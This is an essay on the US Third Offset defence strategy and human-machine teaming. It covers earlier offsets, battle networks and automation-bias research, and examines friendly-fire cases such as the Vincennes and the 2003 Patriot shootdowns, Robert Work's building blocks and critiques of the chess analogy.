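# The Third Offset strategy and human-machine teaming in US military thinking

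## Offset strategies and battle networks before 2014

The Third Offset was a US defence strategy that began in 2014 and wound down in 2017 and 2018. Department of Defense officials wanted to regain a military advantage over China and Russia by pairing soldiers and commanders with artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. The name refers to two earlier periods, in the 1950s and the 1970s, when US planners used better technology to counter larger Soviet forces. Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from May 2014 to July 2017, was the strategy's chief advocate.

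The Third Offset label faded after Work left office, but people still argue over his proposed division of labour between humans and machines. Work argued that machines should speed up human decisions and that people should keep the decision to attack. He allowed an exception for defence, telling Eliason (2017), in *An Interview with Robert O. Work*, that commanders might have to delegate the decision to machines when incoming attacks move too fast for human reactions. Some programmes his office backed also outlived the strategy. Greg Grant, formerly Work's special assistant, told Manea (2025), in *Interview with Greg Grant*, that the best example was probably Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply machine learning to intelligence imagery. Grant helped build the strategy, so his account of its influence deserves some caution.

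### Two offsets against Soviet numbers

A military using an offset strategy seeks a technical advantage large enough to make it stronger than an opponent with more soldiers, tanks or aircraft, without matching those numbers. In *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence* (Manea, 2018), Work traced this approach to the Second World War. Planners estimated that the United States needed more than 200 infantry divisions, he said, but its leaders stopped at 90 to keep enough workers in the factories and relied on air power to make up the difference.

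In the 1950s, the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its key allies in Western Europe, according to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's historians. President Eisenhower thought that tripling US forces in Europe would cripple the economy, so his administration threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, including small ones for use on the battlefield. This was the first offset, and it weakened as the Soviet Union built nuclear forces that could survive an attack and strike back. The threat became hard to believe because a president who used nuclear weapons over a limited attack in Europe would have invited nuclear strikes on American cities.

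By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had roughly matched US nuclear forces and still had the larger army. The second offset, which William Perry led as the Pentagon's head of research from 1977, used accuracy in place of explosive power. Unguided bombs and shells become less accurate with range, so an attacker has to fire many to hit one target. Half of the unguided bombs that US aircraft dropped in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from the aim point. A guided weapon corrects its own path and can be as accurate at its longest range as at its shortest. In the year from February 1972, US aircraft dropped 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia; 5,107 hit their targets directly and another 4,000 fell within 25 feet. *20YY* (Work and Brimley, 2014), a think-tank paper written shortly before Work joined the Pentagon, gives these figures.

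Perry wanted to link such weapons to sensors that could detect targets far behind the front. In a demonstration programme called Assault Breaker, airborne radar would find Soviet tank columns as they formed up, and missiles carrying anti-tank munitions would destroy them before they reached NATO's lines. (Work and Brimley date the programme's start to 1978, but Work later said 1976, before Perry held the post.) Stealth aircraft, better surveillance and a new army doctrine, AirLand Battle, were part of the same effort. Soviet planners took the effort seriously. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet General Staff, said that conventional weapons directed in this way could be roughly as effective as tactical nuclear weapons.

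The evidence is too thin to support Work's conclusion that the second offset convinced Soviet leaders an invasion would fail, and so helped to end the Cold War. Nobody in Eisenhower's administration spoke of a "first offset", and only a few officials called the 1970s programmes an offset at the time. Gentile and colleagues describe the sequence of three as a story that Third Offset advocates used to win support inside the Pentagon, and they point out that no Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested either of the first two. The closest test was the 1991 war against Iraq, which a US-led coalition won within six weeks and with few losses. But less than 10 percent of the American munitions in that war were guided, and later researchers gave much of the credit to the Iraqi army's weakness and the coalition's leadership and logistics.

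### One raid through a battle network

The second offset mainly produced a system for using guided weapons, which military writers call a battle network. It consists of the linked sensors, command posts and weapons that a force uses to find, decide on and strike targets. Robert Work divided the network into four parts, or "grids". One gathers information, one interprets it and issues orders, one acts against the enemy, and one repairs and resupplies the others. His standard example was the British air defence system of 1940, which predated guided weapons.

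Coastal radar first detected a German bomber formation on its way to England, and spotters on the ground picked it up as it came closer. They telephoned their reports to protected operations centres, where staff worked out which reports belonged to the same raid and where it was heading. A commander then chose whether to send fighters, and which squadron. The pilots received the order by radio, found the bombers and opened fire. People made the decisions at every stage, from identifying the aircraft to judging whether they were worth a squadron and finally whether to shoot. The network removed surprise, so an outnumbered air force could gather its fighters in the right place, but the pilots still had to fight at close range with unguided guns.

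In a modern version of the same raid, a cruise missile replaces the bomber and a battery of guided interceptors replaces the squadron. The route from sensor to weapon is unchanged, but no pilot at the end can take a second look. People still decide whether the object on the radar is hostile and whether to launch, and they may have only seconds to do both. Work and Brimley noted that either people or computers could run a local network like this, whereas a theatre-wide campaign still needed both. By 2014 some ships and land bases already had close-in defences that could operate fully automatically.

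### Where the person stands

The interceptor battery is also a convenient example for defining the terms in the debate over these systems. Suppose it protects an air base and its radar detects a fast incoming object.

In one arrangement, software compares an object's speed and path with those of known types, labels it a hostile missile, puts it at the top of a list and recommends launching an interceptor. An officer must approve the launch. The software is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire. If the officer selects the object and the interceptor then steers itself there, the interceptor is a semi-autonomous weapon under US policy, because an operator chose the target. In another arrangement, which may use the same software to label objects, the officer switches the battery to automatic, and it then selects objects and launches at them without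 waiting for approval. The battery is now an autonomous weapon system, which Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy, defines as a weapon that can select and engage targets, once activated, without further intervention by an operator.

An officer who must approve each launch is "in the loop". One who supervises an automatic battery and can stop it is "on the loop". When nobody can intervene in time, people are "out of the loop". An officer's position depends as much on the time available as on the system's design. An officer with a cancel button is on the loop when a single missile takes a minute to arrive, but is in practice out of the loop when thirty arrive within ten seconds.

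Having a person in the loop also does not guarantee that human judgment affects the result. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, can cause two kinds of error. The software may label a returning friendly aircraft as a missile, and the officer may approve the launch without checking the aircraft's altitude or identification signal. Or the software may fail to flag a real missile, and the officer, who has stopped watching the raw radar picture, misses it too. Psychologists had been studying both errors since the 1990s.

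Human-machine teaming is any arrangement in which people and automated systems share a military task. Examples include an officer using advisory software, an officer supervising an automatic battery, and a crewed aircraft flying with uncrewed ones. The term applies whether the person or the machine makes the decisions.

### Why planners thought the advantage was going

For a long time only the United States could afford the satellites, stealth aircraft, tankers and guided weapons that a long-range battle network needs. Chinese and Russian planners saw that network at work in the 1991 Gulf War and, as Grant told Manea, spent decades building the means to fire guided weapons as far, as densely and as precisely as the United States could.

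The US network delivered most of its weapons from aircraft, which need airfields or carriers within reach of the fight, while China's relied on land-based ballistic and cruise missiles. By 2014, according to Work and Brimley, those missiles could already reach US forward bases throughout East Asia and carrier groups far out in the western Pacific, and might soon reach Guam. Russia had improved its long-range air defences and artillery. US planners use the term anti-access/area denial for this combination of weapons, which keeps an outside force from entering a region or moving freely within it.

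Distance made the problem worse. US forces would have to cross an ocean to fight over Taiwan or the Baltic states, then operate from a few ports and airfields whose positions the other side knew. Between 1995 and 2000 the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, ran a series of war games against an imaginary rival with guided weapons as good as America's. The players concluded that attack would tend to beat defence, because the attacker needs only enough missiles to saturate the defender. Cost also put the defender at a disadvantage. Work and Brimley estimated that being sure of stopping one ballistic missile would take two interceptors, at $10 million to $15 million each.

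It is less clear how close the rivals had come, and claims about it grew stronger over time. In January 2014 Work and Brimley wrote that American pre-eminence was "starting to erode". Later that year Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defense, warned that the United States could no longer take its dominance for granted at sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017). Work told Eliason in 2017 that the two rivals had "very nearly" reached parity, and told Manea a year later that they had reached it, though only near their own territory. Gentile and colleagues treat these claims as the perceptions of US defence planners and did not check them against intelligence assessments. The regional claim seems safer because it rests largely on missile ranges and base locations. The rivals did not have parity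 worldwide. Grant, who was as worried as anyone, still described the United States in 2025 as the only country able to sustain a global strike campaign.

### The Work and Brimley paper

Work and Shawn Brimley published *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age* on 22 January 2014. Work was then chief executive of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Brimley was its director of studies. CNAS later called the paper the "intellectual foundation" of the Third Offset. Work and Brimley left the year in the title unspecified to avoid an argument about dates. They borrowed the device from the war games, whose scenarios took place in "20XX".

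Work and Brimley based their case first on rising costs. Pay and benefits for each active-duty service member had risen by 57 percent between 2001 and 2012, and each new generation of crewed aircraft, ships and vehicles cost more than the last. They expected US forces to shrink as a result, just as the spread of guided weapons made heavy losses more likely and numbers more important. They proposed large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems that commanders could accept losing. Swarms of these systems would jam and confuse an enemy's defences and pass the positions of targets to human controllers, who could authorise lethal attacks. Work and Brimley valued swarms partly for reacting much faster than human operators, but waiting for a controller to approve an attack gives up some of that speed.

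Another difficulty with the plan as an offset was that other countries could buy or copy much of the technology. Work and Brimley acknowledged that commercial companies, and no longer government laboratories, were driving progress in computing, robotics and artificial intelligence. *Beyond the Third Offset* (Hasik, 2018) later made this a central criticism, arguing that the United States might not have any lasting advantage in autonomy and artificial intelligence. By then Work had largely conceded the point, telling Manea that the new technologies were unlikely to give a lead as durable as those of the first two offsets and that the United States would have to keep moving to stay ahead of "fast followers".

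Work and Brimley expected people to keep their advantage over machines for some time in situations that were ambiguous or required an understanding of context. Machines would suit simple and predictable tasks, tasks where reaction time was critical, and places where the radio link to a controller might fail. They wrote that Pentagon guidelines required a human in the loop for offensive lethal decisions, which was their reading of Directive 3000.09. The directive's own standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser. Work and Brimley also expected fewer cases to require a human in the loop over time.

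Work and Brimley took their evidence that people and machines would do better together than apart from chess. They cited the economist Tyler Cowen, who had observed that the most successful players were teams of people and computers, and they predicted that whoever mastered the same combination in combat would probably dominate the battlefield. The comparison favors their argument, because chess players see the whole board and cannot disguise their pieces. An officer at an interceptor battery has a partial picture, very little time, and an enemy who is trying to deceive the radar. Work and Brimley recognized this, and they explicitly rejected the belief, popular in the 1990s, that better networks would clear away the confusion of war. But they cited no test of how often an operator under such conditions catches a machine's mistake.

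## What accidents and experiments had shown about supervising automation by 2014

Work and Brimley could have drawn on evidence much closer to their subject than chess. By 2014 the US Navy had shot down an airliner, and the US Army had shot down a British jet and an American one, all using highly automated air defences. Official investigators had published their findings on all three incidents. Psychologists had also spent about twenty years testing how people behave when a mostly reliable computer advises them.

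In the 1988 accident, the crew misreported correct data from the ship's computer, while in 2003 the crews acted on their computers' errors.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner and killed the roughly 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) combines his findings with comments from General George Crist, who had appointed him, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

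The ship's Aegis combat system kept a second-by-second record of what its radar detected. The airliner was climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and transmitting the type of identification code that airliners use, though military aircraft can use it too. But the crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

The F-14 label came from human error and awkward equipment. Under a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but the equipment that received the replies did not follow a selected aircraft unless he moved it by hand. It stayed aimed at the airport for almost 90 seconds and probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. The operator recognised the code as one that Iranian F-14s used and announced an F-14.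 One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else questioned the label.

The equipment did not contribute in this way to the mistake about altitude. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had the same reading in front of him but passed the report on without checking. He later said of the men reporting that he "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers was watching large screens that did not display altitude.

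Fogarty estimated that Rogers had known about a possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds. Rogers spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that books and loose equipment fell off the desks. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision, and Crowe thought Rogers decided to fire only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

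Fogarty found no negligence on the ship. He blamed stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data, and thought Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly over a gun battle. Navy medical specialists suggested calling the petty officer's mistake "scenario fulfillment", meaning that a person already convinced of a story may misread new evidence to fit it. Fogarty wrote that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

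His superiors disagreed about how much the report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, since an attacking fighter could also fly in a civilian corridor, transmit a civilian code and attack from that height. If Crowe was right, even a crew that read its consoles perfectly could not have ruled out an attack in time. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat, and two of his crew took it for a civilian flight. The comparison is limited, though, because the aircraft was not heading for the Sides and the Sides was not fighting gunboats.

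The Vincennes is therefore a weak example of automation bias. Its officers accepted a colleague's word without checking the instruments, which is a similar habit, but the instruments were right. The system's design still made the mistake easier, and Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF equipment follow a selected aircraft. Crowe at first repeated the crew's version of events to the public, saying that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

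### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires guided interceptors at aircraft and missiles. Its computers classify each object on the radar and, as MIT Technology Review explained, show the results to the operators as icons. Operators are in the loop in Patriot's semi-automatic mode and on the loop in its automatic mode.

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the operators saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried its transponder, got no reply, and fired, having had about a minute to decide. US Central Command's investigators concluded that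 the Patriot crew had acted within their rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The British board found that the computer misclassified the Tornado because the aircraft was descending with a dead transponder, which fitted the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria covered missiles from all over the world, but the board thought they should have reflected what Iraq was known to have. The transponder had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery could have queried the aircraft for a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the operators had only a relayed radio link to their headquarters and little idea of what else was in the air.

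The board also criticised the crew's training, which had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Automation bias describes part of this case, since the crew accepted the computer's wrong classification. But they had checked the one thing they could, and the lack of a transponder reply seemed to confirm the classification.

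Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution failed within two weeks. Electromagnetic interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had studied the shootdowns for the Army, thinks the interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

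The F/A-18's pilot, Nathan White, died. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings, as Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*. The false track was a machine error, but the launch also required a human error, because the officer either did not know or did not remember what his order would do in automatic mode. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

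The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, looked for causes beyond the two crews. It found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defence units shared too little information. It also thought Patriot's largely automatic operation suited the war poorly. Designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

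The Army had received warnings before the war. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) wrote that operational tests had repeatedly shown the computer misclassifying aircraft and missiles, but that the Army never passed this on in its training. He had also written an unpublished paper in 1992 on the risks of automated air defence. The evidence that Hawley foresaw these problems comes mainly from Hawley himself, but the 2005 and 2007 findings were public well before the Third Offset began.

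### The jobs that automation leaves to people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, had explained much of the Patriot problem twenty years earlier. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983) she wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated tasks because they considered human operators unreliable. Designers left operators the tasks that designers did not know how to automate, typically watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

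Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited both to monitoring automation and to taking over when it fails. Experiments on attention had shown that even motivated people cannot watch effectively for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens. Taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong. Yet operators lose their skills when a machine does the routine work. If engineers use a computer because it decides faster or better than a person, its operator cannot check every step in real time and can judge only whether the result looks reasonable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

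Bainbridge based her argument on existing research and did not test it with an experiment. Patriot fits it fairly well. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, the Army reduced its Patriot crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War, which is the opposite of what Bainbridge advised. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that some of the skills officers needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had "atrophied". But it attributed this to having trained those officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles for 12 years, so automation may explain only part of the loss.

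### How often people follow a wrong computer

Laboratory experiments can measure how often people miss a computer's mistakes, which accident inquiries cannot do because nobody investigates the mistakes people catch. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the design and figures in more detail.

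Eighty students each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid correctly announced 88, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for the other six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate, so they could catch every mistake by checking the instruments.

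Students who had the aid often did not look, or did not act on what they saw. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 0.18. Researchers call these misses omission errors. Following a wrong instruction is a commission error, and students with the aid made an average of 3.92 out of a possible six. Only one of them made none, and almost a quarter followed all six wrong instructions.

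The students relied heavily on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. When asked afterwards, they estimated that it had announced about 81 percent of events, when the real figure was 94 percent. Telling operators that a system makes mistakes may therefore not stop them from relying on it too heavily.

These were students earning course credit in a simple simulation, and they faced no consequences for missing a gauge. But professional pilots made similar errors when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested them in simulated flights with modern cockpit displays. Some of the pilots later "remembered" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. Similarly, some of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner descending before the launch, although the ship's data showed it climbing.

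### Whether training and expertise remove the effect

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the existing experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They separated automation bias from complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automatic system, and concluded that attention played a central part in both. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A person who seldom finds a mistake has good reason to attend to something else, and so is likely to miss the rare mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices. Practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevented automation bias.

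In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, teaching participants about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, probably because a wrong instruction gives trained people something to check, while a missing alert gives them no prompt. Crews of two made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Adding a second operator may therefore provide less protection than it seems to, especially if both watch the same screen.

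Holding people responsible has had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be held accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but they may already have been more careful people. Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a fault in the operator that retraining can fix, when some of the causes are not in the operator.

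### Matching trust to reliability

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a machine that is right. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called this disuse, and called over-reliance misuse. They found that false alarms were a common cause of disuse, because people who have heard too many stop responding and may then ignore a real alarm. Making operators generally more suspicious would therefore replace misuse with disuse. The aim is for operators to trust a machine about as much as its reliability justifies.

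This is difficult in air defence because enemy missiles are rare compared with friendly aircraft. Suppose a Patriot computer recognised every real missile but mistook one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights it would report about eight false missiles. If it also reported nine real ones, each missile symbol on the screen would be only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A crew told only that the computer never missed a missile would trust the symbol far too much. Patriot did better than this in 2003, when nine of the 11 US engagements were against real ballistic missiles, but two errors in 11 engagements was still an alarming rate.

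There is also good evidence that automation prevents human error. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly, but about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. At those rates, if the students' habits stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about one event in five. That calculation counts every event equally, although missing a gauge reading is much less serious than destroying an airliner.

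Patriot's record also supports automation. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements in 2003 as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of those missiles hurt anybody in the coalition. Although Hawley criticized the system, he accepted that intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to direct each step. If the crew of the Vincennes had relied more on the computer's altitude data, they might not have shot down the airliner. Drawing on earlier research, Cummings (2006) argued in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that full automation is often best for rigid tasks with little chance of failure. Intercepting a confirmed missile fits that description better than deciding whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile. Patriot's automatic mode did both, and Hawley complained that it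 gave operators few points at which to intervene between the two.

### The Defense Science Board's advice in 2012

In 2005 a Defense Science Board panel had warned about misuse of automation and wanted operators to have more control over Patriot. The board's July 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, dealt mainly with uncrewed vehicles and raised a concern about disuse. The 2012 panel thought the Pentagon was making too little use of autonomy, partly because operators and commanders lacked trust in it.

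The two recommendations are compatible, because the 2012 panel did not propose removing people. It argued that every autonomous system works under human supervision at some level, and that designers should treat the person and the machine as one system. It advised the Pentagon to stop ranking systems by their "level of autonomy", a single scale from manual to fully automatic. Instead, it wanted designers to ask which decisions to give to people and which to computers, and how that division should change with the level of command and the phase of a mission. The panel also called for better ways of testing autonomous systems.

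This was close to the division of labour that Work would soon promote, and included a more practical account of how to design one. The arrangement still depended on supervisors who could do the job. According to Hawley, air defence systems had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and officials often considered the requirement met if somebody was sitting at the console.

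## The Third Offset's case for human-machine teaming, 2014–2016

Chuck Hagel, then secretary of defense, launched the Third Offset on 15 November 2014 in a speech at the Reagan National Defense Forum in California. He called it the Defense Innovation Initiative and expected it to affect the Pentagon's budget more each year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*. He named technologies including robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and 3D printing. The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014) reported that he acknowledged the Pentagon did not dominate these fields and would need help from businesses and universities.

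The idea was Robert Work's. *The New DOD Offset Strategy* (FitzGerald and Brimley, 2014) reported that officials had been preparing the initiative since Work's confirmation as deputy secretary. Hagel put Work in charge of the panel that would carry it out. Nine days after the speech, President Obama announced Hagel's resignation. Analysts quoted in CNAS's *After Hagel Exit, Innovation Drives Expected to Continue at Pentagon* (2014) credited Hagel with giving Work the political cover to go ahead. Ashton Carter, Hagel's successor, kept Work as his deputy.

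In January 2015 Work still illustrated the strategy mainly with hardware. His examples in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies* (Work and Palomeros, 2015) included undersea drones, sea mines, railguns and lasers. By the end of the year he had put human-machine teaming at the centre of it. He explained that the Pentagon had run several reviews of technology and of gaps in its forces, and that the same theme had come up in all of them.

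Gentile and colleagues found that the Third Offset's leaders held contradictory views about which technologies the strategy depended on, and Work himself sometimes had no preference as long as a technology came with a new way of fighting. Carter (2016) said in his October *Remarks on "The Path to an Innovative Future for Defense"* that the Pentagon was spreading its investments because nobody yet knew where the advantage would come from.

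### The five building blocks

Work gave his fullest account of the strategy on 14 December 2015, in *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work at the CNAS Inaugural National Security Forum*. He divided it into five "building blocks" and gave examples of each.

Work began with learning machines, meaning software that improves as it takes in data. He thought it could spot early signs of events like Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea, and could point analysts to the satellite data most worth their attention. He also wanted it for jobs where people are too slow. When a US electronic-warfare aircraft met an unfamiliar signal, its crew had to fly home, and specialists had to reproduce the signal before they could devise a response. Two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, aimed to find the response during the same flight. Work's other example was Israel's Iron Dome,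 which calculates where an incoming rocket will land and holds fire if it will hit open ground. Iron Dome makes this decision quickly, but predicting a flight path does not require machine learning.

Human-machine collaboration meant using computers to help people make better decisions faster. Work's example was the helmet of the F-35 fighter, which shows the pilot a combined picture of the data the aircraft collects from all around it. The pilot no longer has to assemble that picture from separate instruments, but may find it harder to notice when the computer has assembled it wrongly.

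Work compared assisted human operations to a car that beeps when it drifts out of its lane. Soldiers would get wearable electronics, head-up displays and perhaps exoskeletons. He distinguished this from "enhanced" operations, such as genetically modifying soldiers to go 48 hours without sleep. In 2015 he said America's adversaries were pursuing enhancement, but a year later he said only that he could easily see them doing so. By September 2016 he was also defining assisted operations more broadly, as connecting every pilot, soldier, sailor and Marine to the battle network, according to *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016).

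Human-machine combat teaming paired crewed and uncrewed systems. The Army had designed its Apache helicopter and Gray Eagle drone to operate together, and the Navy was doing the same with its P-8 patrol aircraft and Triton drone. Drones of the time needed several operators each, and Work wanted one commander to direct a whole swarm. In November 2015, after talking to Paul Kaminski, who had helped develop stealth aircraft, he described a more ambitious version to reporters. A fighter pilot would turn six knobs to give orders to four uncrewed wingmen. According to Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*, one possible order was to scan a sector and launch at anything that did not answer an identification friend or foe query. Friendly aircraft can also fail to answer, as a British Tornado did in 2003 before a Patriot battery shot it down.

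Work's last building block was network-enabled autonomous weapons. His example was the Small Diameter Bomb, which engineers were modifying to work without GPS in case an enemy jammed the signal. Under US policy, a bomb that steers itself to a target somebody has chosen is semi-autonomous, and Work first called this group "semi-autonomous weapons". A few minutes later he shortened the name to "autonomous weapons", and he kept the shorter name in his later lists.

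Work then described how the blocks would work together in an attack on a group of warships. US forces fire seven missiles, and one flies higher to observe how the ships defend themselves. It detects a defence that is not in its library and reports it over the network. A learning machine suggests a response, the mission commander decides what to change, and the next seven missiles get new software before launch. The commander has only the time between salvos to judge whether the machine has interpreted the defence correctly. He admitted that many people in the Pentagon doubted they could perfect and protect such a network.

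### What the chess tournament showed

Work's favourite evidence for human-machine teaming was still chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who went on to develop a form of the game in which players consult computers. People call such a team a centaur, after the half-human, half-horse creature of myth. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament let people and computers team up however they liked. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it using three ordinary PCs.

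At the Reagan forum in November 2015, Work said that the pair had beaten "a field of supercomputers and grandmasters" and that this was a bigger deal than Deep Blue's victory. Two months earlier, in London, he had said that a human and a machine together would beat humans alone and machines alone "70 percent of the time," according to Defense News. He gave no source for the figure in the quoted remarks.

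Work's version left out that the grandmasters could also use computers. Kasparov thought the amateurs won because they were better at directing their machines to study particular positions in depth. He concluded that weaker players with a good process could beat stronger players with a worse one. The tournament is decent evidence that how people use computers matters. It is weaker evidence that a person adds much to a computer, which a single tournament could not have settled.

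Kasparov's conclusion also fits badly with another of Work's arguments. In December 2015 Work said that America's advantage was its people, who had grown up with technology in a democracy and would beat people who had grown up with it under an authoritarian government. Acquisition Talk's *Human-machine teaming and the future of Great Power Competition* (2021) quotes him drawing a less comfortable lesson from the same tournament. He warned that the United States was counting on its troops' combat experience, which Chinese forces lacked, and that inexperienced people with better algorithms could defeat those troops.

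By then the chess teams had lost their advantage over machines. Acquisition Talk suggested that AI systems outperformed human-machine teams. This is to be expected as chess programs improve. A person helps the team by contributing knowledge the program lacks or by catching its mistakes. Once the program is much stronger than any human, a player who overrules it is usually wrong.

The same author still thought Work was right about war, because war is much more open-ended than chess. In *Weak Human, Strong Force*, Phillips-Levine, Kanaan and colleagues (2022) also still used Kasparov's idea, arguing that the force that best used algorithms to support human decisions would win future wars. Kasparov shared their essay. But anyone who defends teaming because war is unlike chess can no longer use the chess results as evidence for it.

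### Time, deception and data

Time is the most obvious difference. The players in 2005 could compare the suggestions of several programs before they moved. A ship's crew facing 60 missiles flying at two or three times the speed of sound has no time to do that. Work said the crew would press the "I believe button" and let the machine fight. The comparison with chess works better for planning. The Defense Science Board found in 2016 that planning an air operation often took several days, which leaves time to question a computer's advice.

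Unlike a chess opponent, an enemy in war can also feed the machine false signals, jam it or hack it, and so mislead the person who relies on it. If the software learns from experience, the enemy can stage events to teach it the wrong lesson.

Data may be the hardest problem. A chess program can learn by playing millions of games against itself, because the rules are fixed and each game has a clear result. Military software has few wars to learn from, and the next enemy will behave differently from the last. Work said in November 2015 that automated systems rely on old data while "a thinking adversary" keeps changing strategy. He meant this as a reason to keep people involved, and it is a good one, because human judgment is more valuable in unfamiliar situations. But the software that advises a commander relies on the same old data, so the commander has to work out which advice is out of date,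 and the software's mistakes are harder to see when the situation is unfamiliar.

### Elkus's objections and the replies

Adam Elkus, then a doctoral student in computational social science, published an early critique, *Man, the Machine, and War*, in War on the Rocks. He pointed out that human-machine teaming was an old idea. In 1960 the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider had proposed a "symbiosis" in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work, and one of his examples was planning a battle. Elkus agreed with Work that full automation was out of the question, but he thought it would be difficult to combine people, with their mental limits, and software that was "narrow and often brittle". He argued that officers' habits and doctrine would have to be translated into a form computers could process, and that officers would have to learn how the computer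 reached its answers.

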